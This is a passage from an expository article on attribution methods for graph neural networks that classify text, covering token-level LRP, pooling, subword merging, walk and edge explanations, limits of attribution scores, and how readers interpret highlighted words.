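CT-LRP starts with the predicted class's score, ignores the other classes' scores, and applies LRP to the GNN. This assigns a relevance to every entry of every post's vector. CT-LRP treats the reply structure as fixed, so relevance passes along the links between posts, but none is assigned to the links themselves.

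Next, it divides each post's relevance among the tokens. The encoder has produced one vector per token and combined them by pooling, usually by taking the average, or mean. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) describes mean pooling as the most widely used method. Let $T_v$ be the tokens of post $v$, and $|T_v|$ their number. Entry $d$ of the post's vector is

$$x_{v,d} = \frac{1}{|T_v|}\sum_{t \in T_v} x_{t,d}$$

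Token $t$ therefore contributes $x_{t,d}/|T_v|$, and under the basic LRP rule it receives

$$r_{t,d} = \frac{x_{t,d}/|T_v|}{x_{v,d} + \epsilon}\; r_{v,d}$$

where $r_{v,d}$ is the relevance of the entry and $\epsilon$ is the same small stabiliser as before. Summed over all tokens, the numerators give $x_{v,d}$, so apart from the effect of $\epsilon$ the tokens together receive exactly $r_{v,d}$. Finally, CT-LRP adds up each token's relevance over all the entries.

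Chin and Lee's printed formula for this step has $x_{t,d}$ in the numerator without the factor $1/|T_v|$, so the tokens of a post together receive $|T_v|$ times the post's relevance. The error multiplies every token in a post by the same number, so it affects the ranking only between tokens of different posts. Suppose a post of 10 tokens and a reply of 40 tokens each have a relevance of 1, spread evenly over their tokens. The correct scores are 0.1 per token in the post and 0.025 in the reply, but the printed formula gives every token a score of 1. Words in long replies would look too dark, and a test that deletes the darkest words first would delete them too early. The omission may be an error in the paper that is absent from the program.

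Chin and Lee's rule for max pooling, which keeps the largest token value in each entry, has a similar problem. Arras and colleagues pass all the relevance to the token with the largest value. Chin and Lee also multiply the relevance by that value, which changes the total and flips the sign if the value is negative. This does not affect their main experiments, which use mean pooling.

### Small averages of large numbers

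Even the correct rule can produce startling colours. Suppose a post has two tokens, whose values in one entry are 3 and −2.9. The average is 0.05, to which the tokens contribute 1.5 and −1.45. If the entry has a relevance of 1 and $\epsilon$ is negligible, the tokens receive

$$\frac{1.5}{0.05} \times 1 = +30 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{-1.45}{0.05} \times 1 = -29$$

The scores correctly add up to 1, but on screen a pale post contains one word in the darkest red and another in the darkest blue.

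A single entry like this can determine the colours in the display, even when it supplies little of the post's relevance. Suppose a second entry has a relevance of 10 and both tokens have the value 1 in it, so each token receives 5. The tokens' totals are then 35 and −24, although the second entry supplied ten elevenths of the post's relevance.

Large opposing scores can be correct. In a linear GNN, a relevance of 1 for a value of 0.05 means the gradient is 20. Each token has half of that gradient, so the scores are again 3 × 10 = 30 and −2.9 × 10 = −29. The model does add two large numbers that nearly cancel, and setting the second token's vector to zero would raise the class score by 29. The scores mislead when readers compare them across posts. A word with a score of 30 looks decisive next to a word with a score of 2 in another post, although its own post barely affected the result.

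The stabiliser $\epsilon$ shrinks such scores but also loses some of the relevance. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the scores of 30 and −29 shrink to 25 and −24.2, and a sixth of the relevance disappears. Arras and colleagues give $\epsilon$ the same sign as the number it is added to, so the denominator always moves away from zero. Chin and Lee's rule, as printed, always adds $\epsilon$, so an average of −0.01 would make the denominator exactly zero.

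### Dropping words that favour other classes

CT-LRP is called "contrastive" because of its last step. This step computes token scores for every class and finds tokens that score positively for both the predicted class and another class. For each one, it removes the token's vector just before pooling, reruns the GNN and compares how far the class scores fall.

Suppose the model labels a thread a false rumour, and "allegedly" has a positive score for both this label and "unverified". If removing the word lowers the score for "false rumour" by 0.2 and the score for "unverified" by 0.5, CT-LRP drops it from the explanation. CT-LRP would keep the word if the two numbers were reversed.

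Filtering changes the display from showing what raised the score for "false rumour", which included "allegedly", to showing what favoured that label over the others. A reader who expects all the evidence will miss the dropped words, and the remaining scores no longer add up to the class score.

The filter also measures something different from the scores it filters. If the program averages over the remaining tokens after a removal, the average changes by $(x_{v,d} - x_{t,d})/(|T_v|-1)$. Removing a token whose vector equals the post's average then has no effect, yet LRP gives that token a full share of the relevance. Chin and Lee describe CT-LRP as needing a single backward pass per class, but the filter also requires a run of the GNN for every shared token.

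They tested CT-LRP on three kinds of GNN and three collections of threads: Twitter15 and Twitter16 combined, the Chinese platform Weibo, and PHEME, which covers several languages. Weibo has two classes and the others have four. Their main measure is fidelity, here the share of threads whose predicted label changes when they remove the highest-scoring parts, averaged over different amounts of removal. They compared CT-LRP with LRP on tokens without the filter, and with three methods that score whole posts: LRP, Grad-CAM and a contrastive form of excitation backpropagation.

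| Threads | Model | CT-LRP | LRP on tokens | Best method for whole posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | BiGCN | 0.488 | 0.526 | 0.116 |
| Twitter | EBGCN | 0.674 | 0.380 | 0.041 |
| Twitter | ClaHi-GAT | 0.555 | 0.546 | 0.120 |
| Weibo | BiGCN | 0.473 | 0.440 | 0.084 |
| Weibo | EBGCN | 0.461 | 0.461 | 0.036 |
| Weibo | ClaHi-GAT | 0.423 | 0.419 | 0.105 |
| PHEME | BiGCN | 0.361 | 0.166 | 0.010 |
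| PHEME | EBGCN | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.017 |
| PHEME | ClaHi-GAT | 0.482 | 0.449 | 0.001 |

CT-LRP beat unfiltered LRP in seven of the nine comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. Chin and Lee report an average gain of 25.77 percent, but most of it comes from two comparisons, and the median gain is only about 7 percent. The evidence for the filter is therefore weaker than the average suggests. On PHEME, the three models' predictions were right only about 42 percent of the time, and all three models did better with a different pooling method.

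The gap between tokens and whole posts is much larger, but part of it comes from the test. A token method can remove the words that support the label from every post and leave the words that count against it. A method for whole posts has to remove both together, so it may pick the right posts and still change few predictions. Chin and Lee similarly suggest that removing a whole post affects the classes more evenly.

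Their description of the test also seems inconsistent with their definitions. They define sparsity as the share of the input that an explanation leaves unhighlighted, so a sparsity of 0.8 should mean removing the top fifth. But they describe removing tokens until only a fifth remained. The effect of removing that much text is weak evidence about the few darkest words that a reader would notice.

### From word pieces to words

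A tokeniser often splits a word into several pieces, and each piece gets its own score. *DePass* (2025), which introduces an attribution method for language models, gives the example of "Catalonia", which becomes "Catal" and "onia". The word's score can spread over both pieces, so a word that mattered may look pale. Most readers expect one colour per word, so the program has to combine the pieces' scores into one.

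*Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the highest score among the pieces. Adding them up would preserve the total relevance, and averaging them would stop words from gaining weight merely because they have more pieces. Suppose a post contains three words whose pieces have the following scores:

| Word | Scores of the pieces | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| misinformation | 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
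| source | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| unreliable | −0.60, 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.50 |

Each rule makes a different word the darkest. Taking the maximum also makes "unreliable" count as evidence for the prediction, even though its prefix counted more strongly against that prediction.

The merging rule does not always matter. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) found the same overall trend whether it summed token scores or took their maximum. However, it merged the tokens of whole examples in a prompt and averaged over many cases, so its finding may not hold for a single highlighted word in one post.

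Merging can also hide useful detail. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) found high scores on negative prefixes and suffixes when a model judged the sentiment of single words, but no clear pattern when the model had to detect negation. In Turkish, where suffixes carry much of the grammar, *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026) reports that stems supplied the broad meaning while suffixes shifted the decision, for instance by reversing the sentiment. Shading the whole word would hide which part affected the decision. However, a highlighted fragment often means nothing to a reader. Delaunay mentions blood pressure readings such as 68/40, which a tokeniser may split into pieces that have no medical meaning on their own.

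### A token's vector contains other words

BERT and most other current encoders are transformers, in which every layer updates each token's vector with information from the other tokens. By the time the vectors are pooled, the vector for "true" may also include information from the "not" before it. The second step of CT-LRP divides relevance among these mixed vectors.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much BERT mixes information between tokens, using 408 sentence pairs. For each token, they computed the gradient of its vector after each layer with respect to every input token, and took the size of each gradient as a share of the total. The median share of the token itself was 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the last. For 30 percent of the vectors in the last two layers, some other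 token had a larger share than the vector's own token.

After the mixing, a word's vector still carries information about that word. The pairs had 58 tokens on average, so if all tokens had contributed equally to a vector, each would have supplied less than 2 percent, and most of the added context came from close neighbours. Brunner and colleagues could also identify the original token for 93 percent of the final vectors, using a learned linear transformation. A highlight at the pooling step is therefore usually in about the right place in the text, but it can still fall on the wrong word or even have the wrong sign.

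Suppose a post consists of the words "not true", with input values of −2 for "not" and 1 for "true". The encoder computes each word's output as three quarters of the input for "not" plus one quarter of the input for "true", so both outputs are −1.25. Their average, also −1.25, is the score for the class "true rumour". Tracing relevance back only as far as the outputs gives each word −0.625. Tracing it back to the inputs gives "not" −1.5 and "true" +0.25. The word "true" therefore counts against the rumour being true in the first display but slightly in favour of it in the second, where the negative relevance of "not" outweighs it.

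The filter in CT-LRP has the same limitation. It removes a token's vector just before pooling, after the other vectors have picked up some of the word's information. If it removed the vector of "not" here, the average would remain −1.25, and "not" would appear to have no effect.

A method can avoid this by tracing the score back through every layer of the encoder. *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval* (2025) uses AttentionLRP, which has rules for a transformer's attention and normalisation steps. *GlobEnc* (2022) combines the mixing in successive layers. Its combined scores agreed with gradient-based scores better than single-layer scores did, especially in deep layers. This supports tracing the whole path, although agreement with gradients does not prove that either set of scores is faithful. Pan and colleagues obtain their token scores from a joined model with standard methods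 such as LRP or input times gradient.

Some encoders can represent a text by the vector of a special marker at its start instead of by an average. At that point all the relevance belongs to the marker, which is not a word, so a program has to trace the relevance back through the layers to highlight any words. Chin and Lee also tried this way of pooling, but on Twitter and Weibo all three models were less accurate with it than with the average.

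### When the nodes are words

If each node is a single word, the node's score is also the word's score. In *Layerwise Relevance Visualization in Convolutional Text Graph Classifiers* (2019), Schwarzenberg, Hübner and colleagues built such graphs from sentences in medical abstracts. Edges connected grammatically dependent words, such as a verb and its subject. A graph convolutional network with two rounds of message passing predicted whether a sentence stated a study's background, objective, method, result or conclusion.

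Each node started from a fastText vector, which is the same wherever a word occurs, so at the input a node represented only its own word. Message passing then mixed information between words along the grammatical links, much as a transformer mixes tokens. Schwarzenberg and colleagues drew the same sentence three times, using LRP to show each word's relevance before the first round of message passing, after the first round and after the second.

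The model correctly gave a sentence about 116 patients the label "result", relying mainly on the vector of "116" after the second round. That vector had taken in information from "total" and "patients" in two steps. A display of the last layer alone would have made the number look decisive, while a display of the input alone would have spread the relevance over separate words. The three drawings together show that the model combined these words, and that "patients" contributed more after it had taken in information from "total".

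To check the method, Schwarzenberg and colleagues deleted grammatical links in order of relevance. The model's performance fell much faster when they started with the most relevant links than when they started with the least relevant. This supports the scores for links, but they did not test the shading of words this way. To make the model easier to explain, they trained it without biases and prevented negative weights in the last layer. Their displays show only positive relevance, so a word that counted against the label stays white.

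The choice of starting vectors can reintroduce the mixing problem. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, note that nodes may start from fixed word vectors or from the hidden states of an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text in sequence. The LSTM's hidden states already contain information from other words, so a highlighted node represents more than its own word, even at the graph network's input.

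In *From Text to Graph*, Yáñez-Romero, Montoyo and colleagues (2025) also use graphs to keep words whole, because they consider the fragments tokenisers produce a poor basis for explanations. They turn each sentence into a tree of phrases and words and take the starting vectors from a language model trained for the task. A GNN then learns to reproduce the language model's answers, and an explanation method highlights parts of the tree. The highlights describe the GNN, though, so even faithful ones can be wrong about the language model if the two models reach the same answer in different ways.

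## What do separate scores for nodes and words leave out?

The scores for every node and word can be correct and still leave out how the nodes and words combine to affect the prediction. Separate scores describe a model completely only if the model just adds up separate contributions, and most GNNs also compute interactions among nodes and words.

### Both papers or either one

Suppose a model gives a paper the score

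$$y = x_P\, x_Q$$

where $x_P$ and $x_Q$ are again 1 if P and Q mention reinforcement learning and 0 if they do not. Neither mention has any effect without the other. On the straight line from a baseline of zero to the real input, both inputs equal $\alpha$, so the gradient for P is $x_Q = \alpha$. Integrated gradients give P the score

$$\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = 0.5$$

and Q the same. The saturated model, in which either mention was enough, produced exactly these scores, and so does a model that adds half a point per mention.

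| Model | P and Q | P only | Q only | Neither | Integrated gradients for P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_P\, x_Q$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $\min(1, x_P + x_Q)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $0.5\,x_P + 0.5\,x_Q$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Two equally red boxes therefore don't reveal whether losing P's mention would cost the whole score, half of it or nothing.

Changing the method only changes which models get the same scores. Input times gradient separates the three models, giving 1 and 1 for the product, 0 and 0 for the saturated model, and 0.5 and 0.5 for the sum. However, a model that adds a full point for each mention would also get 1 and 1, and the product's scores add up to twice its output.

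The missing information is a number for the pair:

$$I_{PQ} = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

This interaction is +1 when both mentions are necessary, −1 when either is enough and 0 when the model just adds their effects. A box for a single paper can't show it, because the interaction belongs to a pair. A display of thirteen papers would need 78 such numbers, one for each pair. If each paper had 100 words, there would be 844,350 pairs of words, before counting groups of three.

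A feature can also matter only because it corrects another one. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such features suppressor variables. It lists integrated gradients, LRP and SHAP (a widely used attribution method based on game theory) among the methods that give them importance. Suppose a paper's first feature is its topic signal plus noise, and its second feature is that noise alone. The best model subtracts the second from the first. For a paper with a signal of 1 and noise of 2, the features are 3 and 2, and input times gradient gives them +3 and −2. The second feature looks like strong evidence against the class, but on its own it contains no information about the topic. The score of −2 is faithful to the model, which subtracts the second feature, but the two scores make sense only together.

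### Scoring a group as one part

One response is to score groups of nodes. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduced SubgraphX, which searches for an important connected part of the graph. It removes nodes from the whole graph step by step and scores the parts that remain. It treats each part as one unit and estimates the unit's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. To do this, it draws random selections of the other nodes nearby and averages how much the predicted probability rises when the unit joins them.

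P and Q together would score 1 in all three models, so the group score shows that the pair mattered but not how P and Q depended on each other. In the product model, the group score is still clearly better than separate, unexplained scores of one half each.

Yuan and colleagues tested SubgraphX on Graph-SST2, a collection of sentences from film reviews in which words are nodes and grammatical relations are edges. One review says that "none of this" violates "the letter of behan's book, but missing is its spirit". The model correctly classified it as negative. SubgraphX highlighted the phrase "missing is its spirit", whereas the other methods highlighted words such as "violates" and "none of this". Yuan and colleagues prefer SubgraphX's phrase because, from a human point of view, "missing" should be the keyword.

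This is an argument from plausibility. The model may well have treated "violates" as negative and missed the negation, in which case the odd-looking highlight would be the faithful one. SubgraphX also considers only connected parts of the graph, so it would return something like a phrase even if the model had combined two distant words. The deletion tests by Yuan and colleagues are better evidence. SubgraphX beat the other methods in five of six experiments, including the one on these sentences. Its search is slow, taking about 78 seconds per molecule compared with 16 for GNNExplainer.

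In *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026), Chen, Xia and colleagues apply the idea to edges. Their example is a nitro group, a nitrogen atom bound to two oxygen atoms, which loses its chemical meaning if an explanation splits it up. They argue that the group contributes more than the sum of its edges and that methods which perturb one edge at a time miss this. Their method, SeeExplainer, divides the graph into clusters, then deletes whole clusters and the edges between them and records how far the class score falls.

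Measuring contributions by deletion does not quite fit the argument. In the product model, deleting P, Q or both lowers the output by 1, so the pair contributes less than the sum of its members. In the saturated model, deleting either one alone changes nothing, but deleting both lowers the output by 1, so the pair contributes more than the sum. Under deletion, a group that exceeds the sum of its members is therefore one whose members can replace each other, not one that only works when complete.

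SeeExplainer also keeps every cluster whose deletion weakens the prediction more than deleting a single edge does on average, and Chen and colleagues read this as a sign of positive joint effects. But a cluster of ten average edges would easily pass that threshold even if their effects simply added up. SeeExplainer also forms the clusters from the pattern of links alone, so they may not match the groups that the model combines. The nitro group is still a good reason to look beyond single edges, but a cluster in the final picture does not show that its edges acted jointly.

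### The route a message took

Node scores also leave out how information reached the prediction. Take the earlier graph in which every node averages itself with its neighbours for two rounds, P and Q are both linked to another paper, S, and R is linked to U. Suppose only S contains evidence, with $w \cdot x_S = 6$. S has a weight of one sixth in T's final vector, so T's score is 1. Input times gradient gives 1 to S and 0 to every other paper.

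Half of that evidence passed through P and half through Q. Blocking the message from P to T in the second round would lower the score to 0.5, yet the display leaves P and Q white. The white boxes are correct as scores for the two papers' own texts, but they don't show that both papers carried the evidence from S.

Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, point out that a node score may reflect the node's importance only in the first layer, and that it does not tell whether the node matters by itself or through its connections. Their method, GNN-LRP, scores walks instead. A walk is a sequence of nodes that follows one piece of information through the network, with one step per round, and a step may stay at the same node. In a linear GNN with two rounds, the walk from $j$ through $k$ to $i$ has the relevance

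$$R_{jki} = A_{ik}\, A_{kj}\; w \cdot x_j$$

The walks S–P–T and S–Q–T each get ¼ × ⅓ × 6 = 0.5.

For non-linear networks, GNN-LRP applies LRP repeatedly. It divides the output among the links used in the last round, then takes one link's share and divides only that share among the links that fed it, and continues back to the first round. This gives a score for each walk, meaning a chain of links from the first round to the last. Adding up the scores of all the walks that start at a node gives that node's ordinary score. If a paper supports the prediction through one walk and counts against it through another, the two scores can cancel and leave the paper's box white.

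Schnake and colleagues trained a GNN to distinguish two kinds of artificial graph. Every node started with the same value, so differences in node content could not affect the prediction. GNN-LRP attributed the prediction mainly to walks that passed through or stayed at the best-connected node. Pope and colleagues' method highlighted important nodes but did not show whether they mattered alone or through their neighbours.

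Schnake and colleagues also compared the methods on a GNN that predicted the sentiment of sentences. In one test, they added words in the order that should raise the output fastest. In a second test, they removed words in the order that should change the output least.

| Method | Average output while adding words (higher is better) | Average change while removing words (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
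| Random order | 15.27 | 22.89 |
| Node scores from LRP | 19.58 | 21.16 |
| GNN-LRP | 20.05 | 20.12 |
| GNNExplainer | 20.23 | 20.37 |

Node scores, which ignore routes, achieved about 90 percent of GNN-LRP's gain over a random order in the test that added words, but only about 62 percent in the test that removed them. Schnake and colleagues suggest that methods which capture combinations of words do better because sentiment depends on those combinations, as with negation. They call GNN-LRP systematically the best method in their benchmark, although GNNExplainer scored slightly better here when words were added.

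The extra detail makes the explanation harder to compute and to read. In the small graph above, six papers produce thirteen walks that end at T. The number of walks grows exponentially with the number of rounds, and the original GNN-LRP needs a separate pass for each walk. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes algorithms that find the most relevant walks in polynomial time. The search is exact for walks between single neurons and approximate for walks between nodes.

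Scoring walks does not solve the problem of P and Q, because each walk starts at a single node. If T collects messages from both papers in the same round and its ReLU responds only when both mention reinforcement learning, the walk from P and the walk from Q receive the same relevance by symmetry. The explanation again does not show that neither paper would have activated the ReLU alone.

### Information from far away

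Scoring edges can show the routes that information takes. To do this with integrated gradients, Schlichtkrull and colleagues multiplied every message by a factor that rises from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). They warn that this systematically understates information that has to travel along many edges, because scaling down messages in later rounds also weakens the gradient for earlier ones.

A short calculation shows the effect. Suppose a value of 1 reaches T over $L$ edges in a row. When every factor is $\alpha$, the output is $\alpha^L$, and each edge scores

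$$\int_0^1 \alpha^{L-1} \, d\alpha = \frac{1}{L}$$

An edge that delivers a value of 1 directly scores 1. When a three-edge route delivers the same value, each edge scores only a third, even though cutting any one of them would lose the whole value. The scores add up to the correct total, but each looks small because the three edges share the credit.

Early rounds get lower scores than late ones because the last edge on a route usually carries the neighbour's own content, $a$, as well as content $b$ from further away. With factors $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the first and last edges, the output is $z_2(a + z_1 b)$. The last edge scores $a + b/2$ and the first scores $b/2$.

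Schlichtkrull and colleagues found a similar pattern in a GNN with three rounds of message passing that answers questions by linking mentions of people, places and other entities across documents. Integrated gradients gave the first round only 11.3 percent of the total attribution, and GNNExplainer gave it 4.3 percent. Yet dropping the first round lowered the model's accuracy by 26 percent, while dropping the last round lowered it by 7 percent. They take this as a sign that neither method was faithful. The comparison is not exact, since removing the first round may also hurt accuracy because the network was not trained on the inputs this produces, but the gap is large and in the direction expected from the calculation.

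GraphMask trains a small network to decide, for every edge in every round of message passing, whether a fixed learned vector can replace the message without changing the prediction much. The network learns this from many examples and decides without access to the final prediction. This is meant to prevent what the GraphMask paper calls hindsight bias, where a search that uses the final prediction finds a small set of edges that happens to reproduce it.

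"Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking" demonstrates the problem with a model that decides whether a graph has more edges of one colour than of another. The model has to count every edge of both colours, but it still answers "yes" if all the edges are removed except one of the first colour. GNNExplainer found only 16.8 percent of the edges that mattered. GraphMask found all of them, and 98.8 percent of the edges it kept were correct. Integrated gradients found 93.5 percent, with 88.3 percent correct. The model had only one round of message passing, so long paths through the graph could not have caused the errors.

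In the question-answering model, GraphMask could drop 73 percent of the messages with almost no loss of accuracy. Over half of the messages it kept were in the first round. Many of these ran along edges between mentions that had no other connection, and such edges were always unnecessary in later rounds. A single score for an edge like this would combine the first round, where it mattered, with two later rounds where it did not.

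### What complete scores cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that, for a large class of methods, even a cleverer reading of the scores cannot reliably recover the model's behaviour.

Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the real input and the baseline. It is linear if the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the two models' scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also requires a class of models flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere, a condition neural networks easily meet. Finally, the baseline must lie outside the small region the user is asking about.

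Suppose $x$ measures how strongly paper P resembles reinforcement learning. Its value is 1, and the baseline is 0. Consider three models:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score for P | Effect of raising $x$ slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| $\min(1, 2x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| $\min(4x,\ 3 - 2x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |

Every complete method must give P a score of 1 in all three, because the score depends only on the two endpoints. The score therefore can't show whether a slightly stronger resemblance would help or hurt. Adding separate terms for other papers to the model doesn't change P's integrated gradient, so the problem remains in a larger graph.

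The theorem states this as a test in which a user applies some rule to the scores to decide, for instance, whether the output would rise. Whatever the rule, the rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers that it can guarantee across all the models in the class add up to no more than 1, which the user could also guarantee by ignoring the explanation and tossing a coin.

This result concerns the worst case, so it does not show that integrated gradients fail for any particular trained GNN. They would behave as expected on a network whose output rises steadily from the baseline to the input. Bilodeau and colleagues also report the problem in neural networks trained on real data, but they used tables and images, so how often it occurs on graphs is unknown. The theorem does not cover GNNExplainer or the plain gradient, which are not complete, or LRP when biases absorb some of the relevance.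 The earlier examples show that these methods can still mislead in other ways.

Some inferences remain possible. A linear model behaves the same way near the input and far from it, so the scores do reveal its behaviour. By definition, the plain gradient correctly predicts the effect of a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, a user can run the model on altered inputs, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this simple approach can do better than SHAP and integrated gradients.

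### Asking a narrower question

Defenders of attribution methods can reply that nobody should expect one map to answer every question. Bilodeau and colleagues themselves say that understanding a model is not well defined without a concrete task, such as finding how income affects a predicted loan default or whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. Chaszczewicz also concludes that explanation methods are not reliable when users have not specified a task.

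The reply is convincing if the user chooses a question before choosing a method. To find out whether T's score depends on P's mention of reinforcement learning, a user can remove the mention and run the model again. Four runs fill in a row of the table for P and Q and distinguish "both" from "either". Testing every combination of thirteen papers takes 8,192 runs, which is practical for a small GNN, but no computer could test every combination of the hundred words in an abstract. To answer a question about routes, a user can block one message or compute the relevance of one walk.

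Integrated gradients also measure something narrow. They divide the difference between the model's output for this graph and its output for a blank one among the papers, assuming all the papers' inputs increase together from blank. For all three models of P and Q, the correct split is half each, which is little help to someone who wants to know whether the prediction would hold without P.

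## What do readers take a highlighted word to mean?

Readers see colours rather than scores. The program that draws an explanation determines which score gets the darkest shade, how negative scores appear and which words stay white. Readers have to work out what a dark word means. In experiments with highlighted sentences, their answers depended mostly on the colour, but also on irrelevant things such as word length.

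### From score to colour

Every colour scale needs a maximum, which can be the largest score in each node, in the whole graph or in a set of explanations. Suppose a display of the citation graph also includes a paper V, two links away from T, that hardly affects the prediction. The table shows how dark some of the words would be under three colouring rules, on a scale from 0 (white) to 1 (darkest). The first two rules ignore the sign of the score, and the third leaves words with negative scores white.

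| Paper | Word | Score | Scaled within each paper | Scaled over the graph | Scaled over the graph, positive scores only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | reward | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| P | learning | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| V | robot | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| V | arms | 0.018 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| R | genetic | −0.45 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0 |

If the program scales the colours within each paper, "robot" is as dark as "reward", although its score is only a twentieth as large. A reader who compares words across papers would think that V mattered as much as P. The program can also shade each box by its paper's total score, but the reader then has to remember that a dark word in a pale box contributed little. Scaling the colours over the whole graph makes words comparable across papers, but all the words in V then look almost white, so the reader can't tell which of them contributed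 most.

The same problem arises when readers compare predictions. If the program scales each explanation to its own maximum, the top word always gets the darkest shade, even when no word mattered much. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) describes this problem for images and recommends using one fixed maximum for a whole set of explanations. When a map is nearly empty, scaling it means dividing by a number close to zero, which can make the picture unreliable, according to *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022).

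Outliers cause the opposite problem. If one token scores 30, as can happen when LRP divides up a small average, a word that scores 2 gets a shade of only 0.07. The other words then all look about equally important, a risk that *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes for images. A common remedy is to cap the scores at the 99th percentile, as *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) does. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) also flattens everything below the 80th percentile.

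These recipes suit images with many thousands of pixels. In a display of thirteen papers with 100 words each, they would give the top 13 words the same shade and leave 1,040 of the 1,300 words white. In a ten-word title, the 99th percentile is close to the maximum, so the cap would hardly reduce an outlier.

If a display ignores the sign of the scores, as the one-colour displays described earlier do, the negative score for "genetic" in R makes the word look like a reason for the prediction. If the program drops negative scores, "genetic" stays white, as if it had no effect on the prediction. Using separate colours for positive and negative scores avoids both errors. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) draws its maps both with absolute values and with two colours.

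### Summary, evidence or cause

A well-chosen scale shows readers which words scored highest, but they still have to interpret the scores. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that people attribute human-like intentions to a model, which they call social attribution, and that highlights shape which intentions people see. Someone who highlights a text may want to summarise it or point out evidence, and readers may assume that a model had one of these aims.

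If readers take the highlight as a summary, they expect the marked text to contain everything that informed the decision and the model to have chosen it before deciding. If they take it as evidence, they expect the marked text to support a decision the model had already made, but not necessarily to be complete. Jacovi and Goldberg say that people may assume on either reading that the marked text alone is enough for the decision. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* that highlights also invite a causal reading, in which changing the marked words should change the model's behaviour more than changing the others.

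Suppose a display marks only T's text in the first four-paper example. This text is evidence for reinforcement learning, and it is enough on its own, since T's vector of (0.4, 0.3) leads to the same answer without any citations. But it is not a complete summary, because P contributed three times as much. The causal reading would also be wrong, because the answer stays the same when T's text is blank.

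Attribution methods such as input times gradient and LRP do not show which reading is right, because they do not test whether the highlighted words would be enough by themselves to produce the answer, or whether the answer would change without them. GNNExplainer comes closer to testing whether the words would be enough.

A highlight can mislead even when researchers would normally accept it as faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss models in which one component selects words and a second classifies the text from those words alone. In their invented example, a film reviewer calls a history of Iran interesting but is disappointed by its short length. The first component has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it infers a negative label. However, its training rewarded it for selecting the words a person would mark, so it passes on only "disappointed", from which the second component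 predicts "negative". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the prediction, but the display doesn't show that "Iran" affected it.

Jacovi and Goldberg note that developers use highlights to find out whether a model used the wrong part of a text or used the right part incorrectly. Here a developer would conclude that the model had used the right word incorrectly, and would try to fix the wrong fault.

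They propose reversing the order, so that the model first decides from the full text and a program then looks for words that lead the same model to the same decision. Readers can then safely take the highlighted words as enough on their own for the decision, but the method does not support the causal reading. In the saturated model, where either mention is enough, highlighting P alone would pass the check even though removing P would not change the score.

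### Rating words with random scores

Schuff and colleagues tested whether people read the strength of a highlight correctly. They showed each of 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from online reviews, with red highlights that supposedly explained the output of a model that judges sentiment. A darker red meant a higher importance score. For each sentence, the researchers picked a random word and asked, "How important (1-7) do you think the word 'X' was to the model?" This produced 7,500 ratings.

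Schuff and colleagues coloured each word by a random score, not a model's output, and drew new scores for each participant. This was the right choice for the question because a real sentiment model would probably give high scores to words like "horrible". If people then rated "horrible" as important, nobody could tell whether they had read the colour or relied on their own view of the word. With random scores, "horrible" is pale as often as "table", so any remaining difference in the ratings must come from the readers. Random scores also cover the whole range of shades evenly. A real model may rely on words that make no sense to people, so readers should be able to understand a strange highlight.

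Highlights without any pattern might lead people to rely on their own opinions more than real highlights would, so Schuff and colleagues later repeated the test with scores from a real model.

They removed 58 ratings because the word was very long or the answer had taken a minute or more, then analysed the rest with a generalised additive mixed model. This model treats the seven possible ratings as steps on a continuous scale. It predicts each rating by adding up curves, one for each numerical factor, such as colour or word length, and further terms for combinations of factors. It also accounts for some people giving higher ratings in general and some sentences tending to receive them. If readers went by colour alone, the curve for word length would be flat.

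Colour had by far the largest effect. Darker words got higher ratings over almost the whole range, so people understood the basic idea of the display. But several other factors also changed the ratings:

- **Word length:** Ratings rose with length up to about eight characters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suspect that the rise came from the larger coloured area behind a longer word.
- **Sentence length:** Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
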